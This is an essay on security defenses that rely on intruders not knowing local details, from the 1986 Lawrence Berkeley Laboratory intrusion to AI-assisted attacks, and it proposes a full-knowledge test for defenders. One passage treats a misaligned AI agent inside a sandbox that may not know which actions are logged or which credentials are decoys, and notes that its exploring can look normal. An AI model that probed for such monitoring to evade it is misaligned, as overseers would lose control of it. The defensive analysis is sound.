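# Defenses that depend on attackers not knowing the local system, and what capable AI does to them

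## Why not knowing a particular system gets intruders caught

An intruder who enters a computer network for the first time usually knows a lot about the products that run there but very little about how their owners have set them up. Many defenses depend partly on that ignorance. The intruder opens a file that no employee ever opens, or changes a record in a way the local staff never would, and the mistake stops or exposes the intrusion. AI models can now supply part of the missing knowledge, so people who run networks have reason to ask how much of their protection has depended on intruders not having it.

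In one of the earliest well-documented cases, in August 1986, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, found the accounts of one machine slightly out of balance. Somebody had created a new user account without a matching billing address, so the laboratory's own accounting program could not balance its books (Stoll, 1988, *Stalking the Wily Hacker*). Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines. Laboratory staff deleted the new account, then detected someone acting as a system manager and trying to alter the accounting records.

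The 75 cents usually mentioned in the story comes from later interviews and does not appear in the 1988 paper. In C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Stoll explained that a $10,000 discrepancy would have pointed to a simple mistake, but 75 cents suggested a problem worth exploring. He attributed the error to a little computer time that an outsider had used without permission, which fits the paper's version if the laboratory had nobody to bill for that time. He told Mckeeman (1992), in *Cliff Stoll tells all*, that he had checked the accounting program and found it working correctly.

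LBL let the intruder continue while it printed his keystrokes and traced his connections. The trace took nearly a year and led to Germany. Over ten months he attacked about 450 computers and entered more than 30. Stoll judged him an experienced programmer who understood system administration, patient rather than brilliant, and content to use techniques others had already documented. He knew the Unix operating system well but apparently did not know that LBL's bookkeeping required a billing address for every account.

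### General knowledge, local details and secrets

General knowledge is what manuals, standards and training teach about a type of product or system, wherever it is installed. The intruder had plenty of it. A local detail is a fact about one installation that general knowledge does not supply, such as its layout, names, settings, routines or normal activity. A local error is a mistake that an intruder makes because he lacks a local detail or guesses it wrongly. The incomplete account was a local error, and the intruder made others at LBL. He knew of flaws that many other installations still had, and he tried to exploit them at the laboratory, which had patched them long before.

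How much local detail an intruder can miss depends on the system's owner. Stoll complained that vendors shipped systems with default accounts and that customers installed them without checking. The manual already describes a system installed that way, so an outsider who has read it knows nearly as much about it as the staff do.

A password is a secret rather than a local detail. Its owner can choose it at random, so expertise doesn't help an intruder guess it, and can replace it once somebody learns it. A network layout is harder to protect because dozens of people need to know it to do their work, it tends to follow patterns that an experienced outsider can partly predict, and changing it means rebuilding something. But passwords can also be predictable and hard to replace. At LBL, a program that tried dictionary words guessed a fifth of users' passwords. A password of that sort is effectively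 a local detail with a short list of likely values. The laboratory also considered changing every password overnight, but found it impractical with over a thousand users and dozens of computers.

### From a missing detail to a caught intruder

An intruder's ignorance protects a system only if several things happen in order. The intruder must lack a detail and either guess at it or explore to find it. The guess must then fail or the exploring must leave a trace, and someone must notice and someone act in time. The LBL case is unusually useful because its records show this sequence breaking down at nearly every step, at one site or another.

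Not knowing a system can expose an intruder only if he needs local details he doesn't have. About 220 of the 450 computers were available when the intruder tried them with obvious account names and trivial passwords. Roughly 5 percent let him in, and 2 percent gave him a system manager's privileges. He needed no local knowledge to get into those machines. On other systems he learned as he went, which Stoll could see by comparing sessions from different dates. A well-funded attacker can learn a great deal about a system. Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, told a conference that in many cases "we know networks better than the people who designed and run ..." The Register (2016) reported.

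The intruder must also need the local detail enough to go looking for it. An intruder who wants little from a system makes few mistakes about it. The man in Germany, for example, used LBL mainly to reach military computers, and he could do that without knowing most of what the laboratory did.

A wrong guess gets an intruder caught only if it leaves evidence that someone notices. At LBL it did, because a locally written program checked accounts against billing records. A site without that check would have had one extra user account and no discrepancy. Exploring is harder to spot, since opening a file looks much the same whoever does it. Defenders have two common ways of making it stand out. One is to compare activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal. Researchers were already building programs that did this in the 1980s, though Stoll preferred the simpler and cheaper method of watching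 for the accounts he knew the intruder had stolen. The other is to plant a decoy, a false machine, file, account or credential that no legitimate user needs, so that any use of it raises an alarm. LBL wrote a set of fictitious memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program, and attached alarms to them. The decoy worked because the intruder believed the files were real. He spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for telephone technicians to complete their trace. Some months later a letter arrived for a secretary who existed only in the memos.

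An intruder's mistakes expose him only if somebody notices them. Of the login attempts on available machines, 82 percent failed on a wrong name or password, and operating systems of the time could record such failures. Yet only five sites, 1 to 2 percent by Stoll's count, contacted LBL about an attempted break-in, though more may have noticed and not reported it. The intruder probably thought he was detected often, because LBL or the authorities warned the managers of the machines he attacked, and they usually shut him out. "In reality, almost nobody except LBL detected him," Stoll wrote. Telephone records from a defense contractor whose modems the intruder had used showed that the attacks had begun many months before LBL noticed anything. Security staff call the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery dwell time. If it is long, the intruder has a chance to learn the local details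 he might otherwise have been caught for not knowing.

Detecting an intruder does little good if nobody acts. Several military bases had detected intruders on their telephone lines but had not bothered to trace them. Stoll recalled on C-SPAN that when he called the FBI, the agent asked how much money he had lost, heard the answer and told him to go away. Before LBL noticed the intrusion, the intruder had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll thought a patient might have been seriously harmed had the discovery come later. Defenders can also lack knowledge of their own systems. Even at LBL the first days went badly, because the clocks on the accounting system had drifted by minutes and the one on the network log by hours, and nobody knew the format of the file that held the network's connections. According to The Register, Joyce's main advice to his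 audience was to know their own networks, down to every device.

A single mistake about the local system may be unlikely to expose an intruder, but intruders make many. Suppose each mistake has a one in fifty chance of leading to discovery, independently of the others. A hundred mistakes then expose the intruder with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, while ten do so with a probability of about 18 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and real mistakes are not independent, since a site that ignores one alarm will probably ignore the next. The example still shows how a defense can work well for years against clumsy intruders and then lose most of its value against an attacker who makes a tenth as many mistakes.

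### Designing for an enemy who knows the system

Cryptographers faced a version of this problem in the age of the telegraph. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. He meant secrecy about the tables, code dictionaries and apparatus, as distinct from the key that sets them up for a particular message. If too many people hold such material, any engagement that one of them takes part in may compromise it, even if they are all loyal. He wanted a method that the army could teach openly in its schools and that neighboring countries were free to copy.

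Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form of the principle: the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge, though they need not publish it. Kerckhoffs also required that correspondents be able to change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this requirement. Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because each one is a possible point of failure. A network's layout and routines are poor secrets by that standard.

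In 1949, the American mathematician Claude Shannon formalized the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, each with a probability of use. The key specifies which transformation the sender applies to the message. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, but not the key. Later writers shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows the system.

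Shannon had two replies to the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. First, assuming that they do is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic," because one must expect an enemy to find the system out eventually. Second, a codebreaker who is unsure of the system can treat that uncertainty as part of the key, giving each possible type of cipher a probability. The uncertainty can then be roughly measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Not knowing which of three equally likely types the sender used amounts to about 1.6 bits, compared with about 88 bits for the key of a simple substitution cipher, which can be any rearrangement of the 26 letters. On this view, not knowing the local details hinders an attacker somewhat, but one who knows how most organizations build their networks has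 a good chance of guessing many of them.

People have never fully followed the principle in practice. Kerckhoffs reported that authorities of his day disputed both the principle and the demand that a cipher be unbreakable. Some argued that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that lasted that long was good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages matter for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. The present debate over whether obscurity is worth having still includes the argument that hiding things at least delays attackers.

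The principle is also hard to apply to networks because they differ from ciphers. The designer of a cipher, which has only one function, can put everything that must stay secret into a key. Hundreds of people have to be able to work in a network, and much of its defense consists of noticing behavior that does not belong. A decoy is useless if the attacker can recognize it, and changing a key will not fix it. Shannon's theory left out methods that hide the existence of a message, which he called primarily a psychological problem, and decoys closely resemble those methods.

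An ignorance-dependent defense is one that loses most of its effect once the attacker has a correct description of the system. LBL's billing check was one, at least against this kind of error, because it caught only people who did not know the billing rule. A strong random password is not, because an attacker with a correct description of the login system still does not know the password. Security teams can apply Shannon's assumption by running a full-knowledge test, in which testers receive a complete and correct description of the system beforehand.

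### An outsider with an AI model, and an agent already inside

Two adversaries now put these defenses under pressure. One is a person who uses AI to attack someone else's system. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The attacker did not originally aim for the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. Without any prior context about industrial systems, Claude identified a server on the office network as a gateway to that equipment and researched the vendor's documentation.

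The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT), so the AI model was supplying the general knowledge. The model also gathered local details from inside the network and revised its tools as they failed, which let the attacker adapt quickly to a configuration nobody had described beforehand. Automated password guessing against the gateway still failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker breached the OT environment. A long run of failed passwords is also very easy to notice if someone is watching.

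Operational technology (OT) matters here because an intruder's mistakes and successes both have physical effects. The FBI and EPA say that water utilities in at least seven US states have reported attacks on their controllers since 27 July 2026, and that some of this activity degraded water operations. In August the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were preparing to target Siemens controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. Their advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, described AI as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such scripts. An attacker can imitate a common monitoring tool using only general knowledge, but the imitation can still go wrong if the attacker doesn't know whether a particular plant uses that tool, from which machine and at what hours.

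The other adversary is a misaligned agent, an AI agent that pursues a goal by means its developers or users did not authorize. It does not have to break in, because a company gives it an account, tools and a task, often inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the program or agent that runs in it. The agent may run on the same model as the outsider's assistant and have the same general knowledge, but its developers did not build it for that one installation. It may not know which of its actions are recorded, which credentials are decoys, or whether the network around it is a working one or a cyber range, a simulated network built for practicing or measuring attacks and defense. A wrong guess about any of these is a local error, like the missing billing address. The agent does have one advantage over the man in Germany, because its assigned work often includes reading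 local files and settings. Exploring that would expose an outsider can therefore look normal against the baseline.

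## Finding which defenses depend on attacker ignorance

The people who run a system can find the defenses that depend on ignorance by asking what each one would still stop if the attacker had a full and correct description of the system. The description includes whatever a well-informed employee could write down, such as the network map, machine names, software settings, staff working hours, alarm thresholds and the list of decoys. It leaves out only randomly chosen secrets that can be replaced, such as encryption keys and strong passwords.

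Random keys are easier to replace than designs. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, pointed out another advantage in Freedom to Tinker's *Security by Obscurity*. People can calculate how much work an attacker needs to guess a random key, but they can't predict how long someone will take to guess a design. Felten did not expect anyone to give up other secrets altogether, but he advised being careful about which ones to rely on. A navy sending a troopship across an ocean, for example, cannot encrypt the ship, so it has to hide the route.

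A defense survives the test if it would stop about as much against an informed attacker as it did before. It weakens if it would stop only some attacks, or would still force the attacker to do something slow or visible. It fails if it would stop nothing that an informed attacker tries, although it may still stop people who don't know the system. An AI agent whose assigned work includes reading configuration files may be almost as well informed as this attacker from its first day.

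When a defense fails the test, its owner should also ask how quickly they could change it so that the attacker's description is wrong again. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) contrasts a high wall, which stops attackers even though they can see it from far away, with a pit covered by leaves, which works only until they learn where it is. But an owner who fills in some pits and digs others at unpredictable times between attacks can make even a perfect map useless. Rearranging a network can take months, moving a decoy file takes minutes, and a computer can pick a new random number in less than a millisecond.

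Some owners will be unable to write the description because nobody on the staff knows enough. That is a useful finding, since an intruder who explores for a few weeks may come to know the system better than the staff do. Owners who can write the description should keep it off the network, because it would be the most useful document an intruder could find there.

### Eight kinds of defense

Unusual layouts, names and ports protect a system because standard attack tools look in the standard places. A port is a numbered address at which a computer listens for one kind of connection, and administrators sometimes move a service such as remote login away from its usual port. When somebody publishes a new flaw in that service, attackers scan the whole internet on the usual port and miss the machines that listen elsewhere, which gives the owners of those machines a few days to install the fix. An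 attacker who has a description of the system connects to the right port at once, so the defense fails.

Rare or proprietary technology, which is common in OT, protects for a similar reason, but it holds up better against an informed attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends variety as one technique in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*. Attackers have to put more effort into tools that work on several kinds of target, and they are more likely to waste or expose their methods by using them where they don't fit. An attacker with a description of the equipment knows how it works but still has to obtain or write software that can communicate with it, and to understand the physical process well enough to cause a particular effect. The description therefore weakens the defense, which comes close to failing where the equipment carries out any correctly formatted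 command. Many older industrial controllers do this because they can't check who sent the command.

Old, undocumented systems are less secure than other rare technology, even though attackers have less to learn from. There is no manual to study, and the employee who installed the machine may have retired years ago. But these machines have usually gone a long time without security updates, so once an attacker has a description, there is little left to stop an attack. The owner also doesn't know what the machine normally does, and so can't recognize when it does something else.

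Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline. An attacker who knows the baseline can work at the usual hours, from the usual machines and with the usual tools, so much of what used to look strange will look ordinary. But some goals require abnormal activity however much the attacker knows. If a server normally sends out a gigabyte a day, an intruder who adds no more than 5 percent to that traffic needs 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to copy a terabyte, but only four days to copy a 200-megabyte file. Knowledge of the baseline therefore weakens anomaly detection, but defenders can work out which assets it still protects.

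Many security products keep their detection rules and thresholds secret, so an attacker has to set off an alarm to learn what triggers it. Swire's 2001 draft gives a reason to expect such secrets to last. A hidden camera can film many burglaries without the burglars learning where it is, whereas anyone who sees somebody fall into a pit learns where the pit is. The comparison fails when burglars can buy the same camera and take it apart. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) describes how the security firm TrustedSec used language models to study five commercial products that monitor individual computers for signs of attack. The models cut the time needed to understand a product's hidden logic from weeks of work by skilled specialists to days, although people still had to check the results. Much the same approach worked on every vendor's product, because any product that makes decisions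 on a customer's computer has to keep some of its rules there.

TrustedSec did the work internally, and Elze's article contains no measurements beyond the change from weeks to days, but it is direct evidence that skilled people can learn rules of this kind without touching the victim's network. Once attackers know them, such rules keep their value only if they cover something the attacker cannot avoid doing. A rule that covers just one of several ways to do it loses most of its value.

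Decoys fail against an attacker who knows which ones they are, because the attacker leaves them alone. Elze nevertheless recommends false files, accounts and credentials to organizations whose security products have become predictable. The advice makes sense against an attacker who has studied only the product, since the product's rules don't identify a company's false accounts. It would not help against an attacker who had read the company's own list of decoys. Decoys are easy to move, though, so the company can soon make that list out of date, provided it keeps the new list from whoever got the old one.

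Modern operating systems put the parts of a program at random positions in memory each time it starts. Many attacks on flawed programs depend on knowing where a piece of code or data is, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The full description includes the number of possible positions but not the one in use. With 2²⁸ positions, a single guess has about a one in 268 million chance of being right. With only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, an attacker who can keep trying needs about 33,000 guesses on average, and picking a new position after every crash only doubles that. The defense still works if there are enough positions and the program has no second flaw that lets the attacker read the current one.

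Login codes that expire after a minute and credentials that a server issues for a single session also survive. Frequent renewal helps them more than it helps memory positions, because it limits how long a stolen value is useful. NIST describes random change as a technique that defenders always combine with another, such as moving valuable data from place to place. The randomness has to apply to something the attacker needs.

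Some internal routines fail as defenses and others survive. Staff may spot a forged invoice because it uses the wrong form, writes the order number in the wrong style or goes to the wrong clerk. All of those details are in the description, so a payment format fails. In a call-back, the clerk telephones the supplier at a number already on file before changing the supplier's bank details. Knowing the rule, the number and the clerk's name does not let a fraudster answer the supplier's telephone. The call-back survives as long as the clerk ignores any number given in the request and the fraudster cannot alter the file.

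### An invented water utility

Suppose a utility supplies 9,000 people from two wells. It has one treatment building, a pumping station several miles away and an office with eleven employees. The manager and a contractor spend an afternoon listing the utility's defenses and applying the test to each.

| Defense | What it would still stop if the attacker had a full description | Result |
|---|---|---|
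| Remote login on an unusual port | Nothing | Fails |
| Physical security key required for remote login | Anyone without a key, including someone with a stolen password | Survives |
| Unpublished rules in the security product on office computers | Attacks that require behavior the rules cover | Weakens |
| Decoy file of control-system passwords on the office server | Nothing until somebody moves it | Fails |
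| Random memory layout on the office server | Most attacks that need to know a memory position | Survives |
| Standard form for supplier invoices | Nothing | Fails |
| Call-back before any change to a supplier's bank details | Requests from anyone who cannot answer the supplier's telephone | Survives |
| Alarm when chlorine dosing departs from the past 90 days | Doses outside the usual range, but not harmful changes within it | Weakens |
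| Dosing pump too small to raise chlorine above the safe limit | Any overdose through that pump, but not a halt in dosing | Survives |
| Proprietary controllers at the pumping station | Attackers who cannot obtain or write the software to command them | Weakens |
| Undocumented 1990s computer that connects the pumping station to the office | Nothing | Fails |

Four defenses fail, three weaken and four survive, but these totals matter less than whether any defense survives on each route to something valuable. The unusual port fails, but an attacker who finds it still needs a security key. The invoice form also fails, but a fraudster trying to redirect a supplier's payments still has to get past the call-back. At the pumping station, an informed attacker would face only an old computer that stops nothing and controllers that cause some delay. The station, which had seemed safe because nobody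 understood it, should come first in next year's budget.

The table also shows that the security product's rules, the decoy file and the dosing alarm, the three defenses that exist mainly to raise an alarm, all fail against an informed intruder. The surviving defenses would block the intruder at several points, but the intruder could spend a long time on the office network without the staff knowing. A utility that counted only its barriers would have missed this detection problem.

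A real utility would need to check its answers. The manager might believe that the clerk always calls the number on file, when on busy days the clerk calls the number in the email. The afternoon's work produces a list of beliefs about the defenses, which a full-knowledge test can then confirm or refute.

### The dispute over obscurity

A defense that fails the test may still stop most attackers, since few have a full description. Security specialists disagree about whether that makes it worth having. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, wrote that secrecy usually contributes "only to a false sense of security." He wrote this after the US Department of Homeland Security had urged regulators to keep reports of telephone and network outages secret, arguing that they would give terrorists a "virtual road map." Those on Schneier's side argue that secrecy harms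 defenders, because an owner who believes that nobody can find a flaw has less reason to repair it, and customers who don't know about the flaw cannot protect themselves.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, support this view with game theory. In their model, well-meaning and malicious hackers of equal skill choose which systems to examine. The first to find a flaw in a system reports it if well-meaning and exploits it if malicious. Only closed systems take effort to examine, and malicious hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw. Park and Park prove that, when enough hackers take part, malicious hackers are more likely to be the first to find flaws in a closed system than in an open one.

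An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose finding a flaw is worth 1 to a well-meaning hacker and 5 to a malicious one, and examining the closed system takes 2 off either hacker's payoff. The well-meaning hacker will never choose the closed system, because even if they were certain to find a flaw, they would lose 1. The malicious hacker can share the open system and win half the time, for an average gain of 2.5, or take the closed system alone and gain 5 − 2 = 3. The malicious hacker therefore chooses the closed system, and its secrecy keeps out only the hacker who would have reported the flaw.

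The argument applies well to a firewall that thousands of companies use, but poorly to the water utility's network map. Park and Park point out that if five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7 percent. But no well-meaning stranger is examining the utility's internal network, and doing so without permission would be a crime in most countries, so publishing the map would attract no helpful scrutiny. Schneier's other point, that secrecy makes owners complacent, does apply to the utility, as the pumping station shows.

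The opposing side regards obscurity as an added layer that makes attacks harder. A blog post from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, took a moderate version of this position, arguing that obscurity "actually works in many cases" but that nobody should depend on it as the primary protection. Supporters often cite a precaution used with WordPress, a program that runs many websites. WordPress stores its data in tables whose names all begin with the same few letters, and site owners can change that prefix. One owner had changed his before 2015, when attackers began using automated programs to exploit a flaw in an add-on on his site. The attackers destroyed other sites but not his. He later ran a published version of the attack against his own site, and it failed with an error because it used a table's default name. The flaw was still there, and a slightly different attack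 would probably have worked, but the prefix had protected the site for the few days until he installed the fix.

Some broader evidence suggests that ignorance slows attackers down. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that researchers disclosed in full with attacks on flaws that they disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. These flaws were in widely used software, so the comparison supports the general point but doesn't show how much an odd network layout would delay an attack on a utility.

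*Gaming security by obscurity* (Dusko Pavlovic, 2011) makes the most theoretical case for obscurity. Game theorists distinguish a player's secrets, such as the cards in a poker hand, from the player's type, which includes habits and attitude to risk. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as a game in which everyone knows the types and only the secrets are hidden, so a burglar may know how the lock works but does not have the key. Pavlovic argues that in real security the types are hidden too, and that defenders improve their odds by studying the attacker's type and concealing their own. Parents do this when they fit a child-proof latch, which has no key and works only because a toddler does not understand the mechanism.

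Pavlovic also gives a reason to value local errors. Attackers outside a fortress need only one way in, while its defenders have to cover them all. Once inside, the attackers have to hide every sign that they don't belong, because the defenders need to spot only one. He illustrates this with a game in which the defender gives up a little territory as bait and watches how the attacker moves in. The defender wins in the long run if it starts with enough territory, but Pavlovic acknowledges that his simplified attacker takes every bait. A defender facing an attacker with the full description would not have that advantage.

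Pavlovic's other proposal assumes that the attacker has the system's code, so it isn't a defense of hidden designs, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. He concedes that reverse engineering, or recovering a design from the finished product, is usually effective enough that nobody should rely on its being hard. He asks instead how many steps of reasoning it takes to get from the code to a working attack, which he calls logical complexity. An attack might be easy to run and still very hard to invent. His extreme example is a system that could be broken only by an attack that also yields a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem with a million-dollar prize. It could safely guard a million-dollar bank account, because a thief would leave behind a proof worth at least as much. Such a system would pass the full-description test, but it would depend on attackers being unable to invent the attack.

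Of NIST's 14 techniques for keeping systems working under attack, two apply only to deliberate adversaries. These are deception, which includes hiding things, and unpredictability. NIST expects deception to delay attackers, waste their resources and raise their risk of discovery. The list also includes techniques that need no secrecy, such as limiting what each user may do and segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. An organization could follow the list by choosing only deceptive techniques, but it would then have very little protection against an attacker who knew the system.

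### Whether studying a system is still slow and costly

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to determine when each side is right by considering how much disclosing a fact would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little in open-source programming, while the reverse is true in military planning. A fact that would help both is best shared with selected people, and one that would help neither may as well be public. The utility's network map belongs with the military cases, and the design of its widely used firewall belongs with the open-source ones. The manager can keep the map private even without believing that its secrecy provides much protection.

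Swire then explained why secrecy tends to work better for a military base than for a computer. Secrecy is most effective against a first attack, and loses its value when attackers can probe easily, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they found. In an example from his 2001 draft, a software designer sets traps on eleven of the twelve ways to tamper with a program, and triggering any trap permanently disables that copy. An attacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of ruining it on the first try, but an attacker with twelve copies is certain to find the safe way and will ruin five or six of them on average.

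The cost of probing is an explicit variable in Swire's model, so cheaper probing changes the model's result without undermining the model. The argument that obscurity is a useful extra layer depends much more heavily on that cost. So does the database prefix example, because the attackers were running one fixed program against many sites and adapting it to a single blog was not worthwhile. If control of a small website is worth $5 to an attacker and adapting the attack takes a person an hour, at $50, nobody will do it. If an AI model can adapt it for 50 cents, the attack is profitable on every such site. Protection of this kind can therefore disappear for a whole class of targets at about the same time, rather than gradually.

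The owner of the WordPress site does not think that point has arrived. He once gave Claude Opus 4.5 a hard security puzzle that he could not solve himself. The model solved it in four and a half hours for about $300, and he doubts that attackers would spend that much on each attempt. This was one puzzle, at an old price, with a model that Anthropic has since superseded. Even a cost of $300 per attempt would protect a blog but not a water utility or a hospital. Venture in Security (2026), an industry newsletter, argues instead that the cost of investigating a target is approaching zero and that obscurity no longer works as a defense. It presents no data, but it does point out that many organizations had been relying on attackers having too little time to look at everything.

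Pavlovic's argument for concealing the defender's type holds only while the type is hard to work out, so it weakens as systems become easier to study. Pavlovic's other argument, from logical complexity, depends on attacks being hard to invent, and AI models that reason and program well make that easier too. Park and Park expect AI to strengthen their conclusion, because it may bring in more hackers and make the flaws they find more valuable to the malicious ones. But their model also assumes that closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. If AI removed that difference, both kinds of system would be equally attractive to everyone, and in the model secrecy would neither help nor harm. The claim that secrecy makes owners complacent doesn't depend on how hard attacks are, but the complacency becomes more serious as attacks get easier.

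NIST's reasoning holds up better than the argument based on effort alone because it includes the attacker's risk of being noticed. NIST recommends moving valuable resources around partly because an attacker who has to search for them again is more likely to be noticed. A faster attacker still has to search, and the search can still leave traces if someone is recording activity. AI makes it much easier to study manuals, purchased products and stolen documents out of the victim's sight, but it doesn't necessarily make exploring the victim's network less visible.

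The manager of the invented utility can use this difference to decide how urgent each failure is, by asking where an attacker would have to go to learn the missing detail. A scan from outside will find the unusual port within minutes, and utilities are scanned so often that nobody will pay attention to one more. The invoice form is on hundreds of documents in suppliers' files, which the utility does not control. Only the manager and the contractor know which file is the decoy, and the only written record is on paper in a locked drawer. All three defenses fail the test, but the decoy is likely to keep working longest.

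## Reading past intrusions for the mistake that exposed them

The full-description test predicts what an informed attacker would do. Owners can compare such predictions with incident reports, some of which record what gave a real intruder away. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how intruders direct malicious software from outside a network, makes the same point as Pavlovic, that a single mistake can expose an intruder who is already inside.

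The mistake that exposed an intruder may not have come from ignorance of the local system. Some intruders are careless in ways that would cause trouble on any network, and others do everything correctly and still leave a trace. Local knowledge prevents only the mistakes that come from lacking it, so a system owner who is reassured by a famous hacker's mistake needs to know what kind of mistake it was.

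### What to ask of an incident report

When reading about a past intrusion, it helps to ask what somebody noticed first, whether an intruder with perfect local knowledge would have caused that sign too, and whether the mistake exposed the intrusion or only spoiled its effect.

The first sign of an intrusion has to be something that a person or a machine registered at the time, such as an alert or a shutdown. At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, it was the unbalanced accounts. Headlines usually feature the most memorable error, which may not be what exposed the intrusion, since investigators may have found it weeks later.

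The reader can judge the effect of perfect local knowledge by imagining the same intruder, with the same skill and goal, but with a full description of the system. If the event that exposed the intruder would then not have happened, it was a local error. If it would still have happened because the intruder did poor work, it was general carelessness. If nobody could have reached that goal without causing it, it was a trace that even an accurate intruder leaves. The goal has to stay the same because any intruder can avoid leaving traces by not breaking in.

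An intruder whose attack fails unnoticed can correct the error and try again. If a burglar breaks a key in the lock, for example, the owner may put the damage down to wear. But a burglar who wakes the owner is in trouble even if the safe is already open.

### Two programs that slowed computers down

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself from computer to computer across the internet. Eugene Spafford recorded in *The Internet Worm Incident* that it exploited flaws in Unix utility programs, reached thousands of machines and disrupted normal work for many days.

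Administrators noticed the load. According to *A Tour of the Worm*, those who managed to list the processes on their machines saw dozens or hundreds they could not explain. New ones appeared faster than the administrators could stop them, and a restarted machine slowed down again within minutes.

eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* explains that Morris took care to hide the program and that it carried no code to damage or steal data. Spafford told the magazine that it "took systems down from load." Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) describes it as a network mapping tool meant to be harmless. If so, the overload both exposed the worm and defeated its purpose.

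Morris's mistake was general carelessness, and a full description of every site would not have helped him avoid it. If an infected machine received another copy every five minutes and no copy ever stopped, it would be running 96 extra copies after eight hours, whatever its name, settings or owner. These numbers are invented, but Morris could have found the real ones by testing the program on a few disconnected computers.

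In 2024 a slowdown also exposed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Two releases, from late February and 9 March, contained code that could compromise SSH, the program administrators commonly use to log in to machines remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) warned that anyone looking through the project's public repository would have seen nothing wrong.

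In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Andres Freund (2024) told a security mailing list on 29 March that he had noticed odd symptoms for several weeks on machines running Debian's development version. Logins used a lot of processor time, and a memory-checking tool reported errors. He first thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ Utils, then found the backdoor in the original project's releases.

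The backdoor is harder to classify than the worm. Extra code always takes time to run, so a slight delay was probably unavoidable, though a better programmer might have made it too small to notice. The memory errors look more like ordinary defects. Neither symptom came from ignorance of Freund's machines in particular, because whoever planted the backdoor was sending the same code to everyone.

Sending it to everyone also made it more likely to reach someone like Freund. Maschmeyer describes a general dilemma in which the more systems an operation affects, the more likely one of the victims is to discover it. His example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. An antivirus company in Belarus found it in 2010, after it had spread far beyond the plant.

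If one administrator in 10,000 would investigate a slow login, an intruder on ten machines has about a 0.1 percent chance of encountering such an administrator, and an intruder on 50,000 machines has a more than 99 percent chance. To avoid that administrator through local knowledge, the intruder would need to know the local details of all 50,000 machines.

### Bangladesh Bank's misspelled payment order

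In early 2016, thieves who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the central bank, sent nearly three dozen payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it kept an account. Four orders totaling about $81 million went through to the Philippines. The fifth would have sent $20 million to a Sri Lankan non-profit called the Shalika Foundation, but the thieves misspelled "foundation" as "fandation." Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked about it and alerted Bangladesh Bank, which stopped it, according to Stabroek News' *How a hacker's typo helped stop a billion dollar bank heist* (2016).

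The thieves could have avoided the misspelling without knowing anything about Bangladesh Bank, so it was general carelessness. But the payment might have failed even with the correct spelling. Reuters, whose report the newspaper carried, found no Shalika Foundation on the list of registered Sri Lankan non-profits, and a bank that checked the list could have queried the order.

The misspelling also stopped much less money than its fame suggests. Finextra's *Poor spelling thwarts Bangladesh Bank hackers* puts the other blocked payments at up to $870 million. If the thieves tried to move $971 million, the misspelling stopped 2 percent of it, other checks stopped nearly 90 percent, and the thieves got the remaining 8 percent.

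Accounts differ on what stopped the larger sum. Finextra reported that the Federal Reserve became suspicious because so many orders sent money to private entities, and Fortune (2016) also mentions the unusually high number of orders. According to Market Realist, an automated system flagged the word "Jupiter", the name of the bank branch near Manila where the money was going, because it happened to match the name of an unrelated business. Both explanations could be true if the match delayed the orders long enough for somebody to look at them properly. Finextra's has more support, since Fortune's report agrees with it.

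If the word "Jupiter" stopped the payments, the thieves made a local error, because they would have known the name was on the screening system's list if they had had a full description of that system. They were also unlucky, since the same match would have held up an honest customer.

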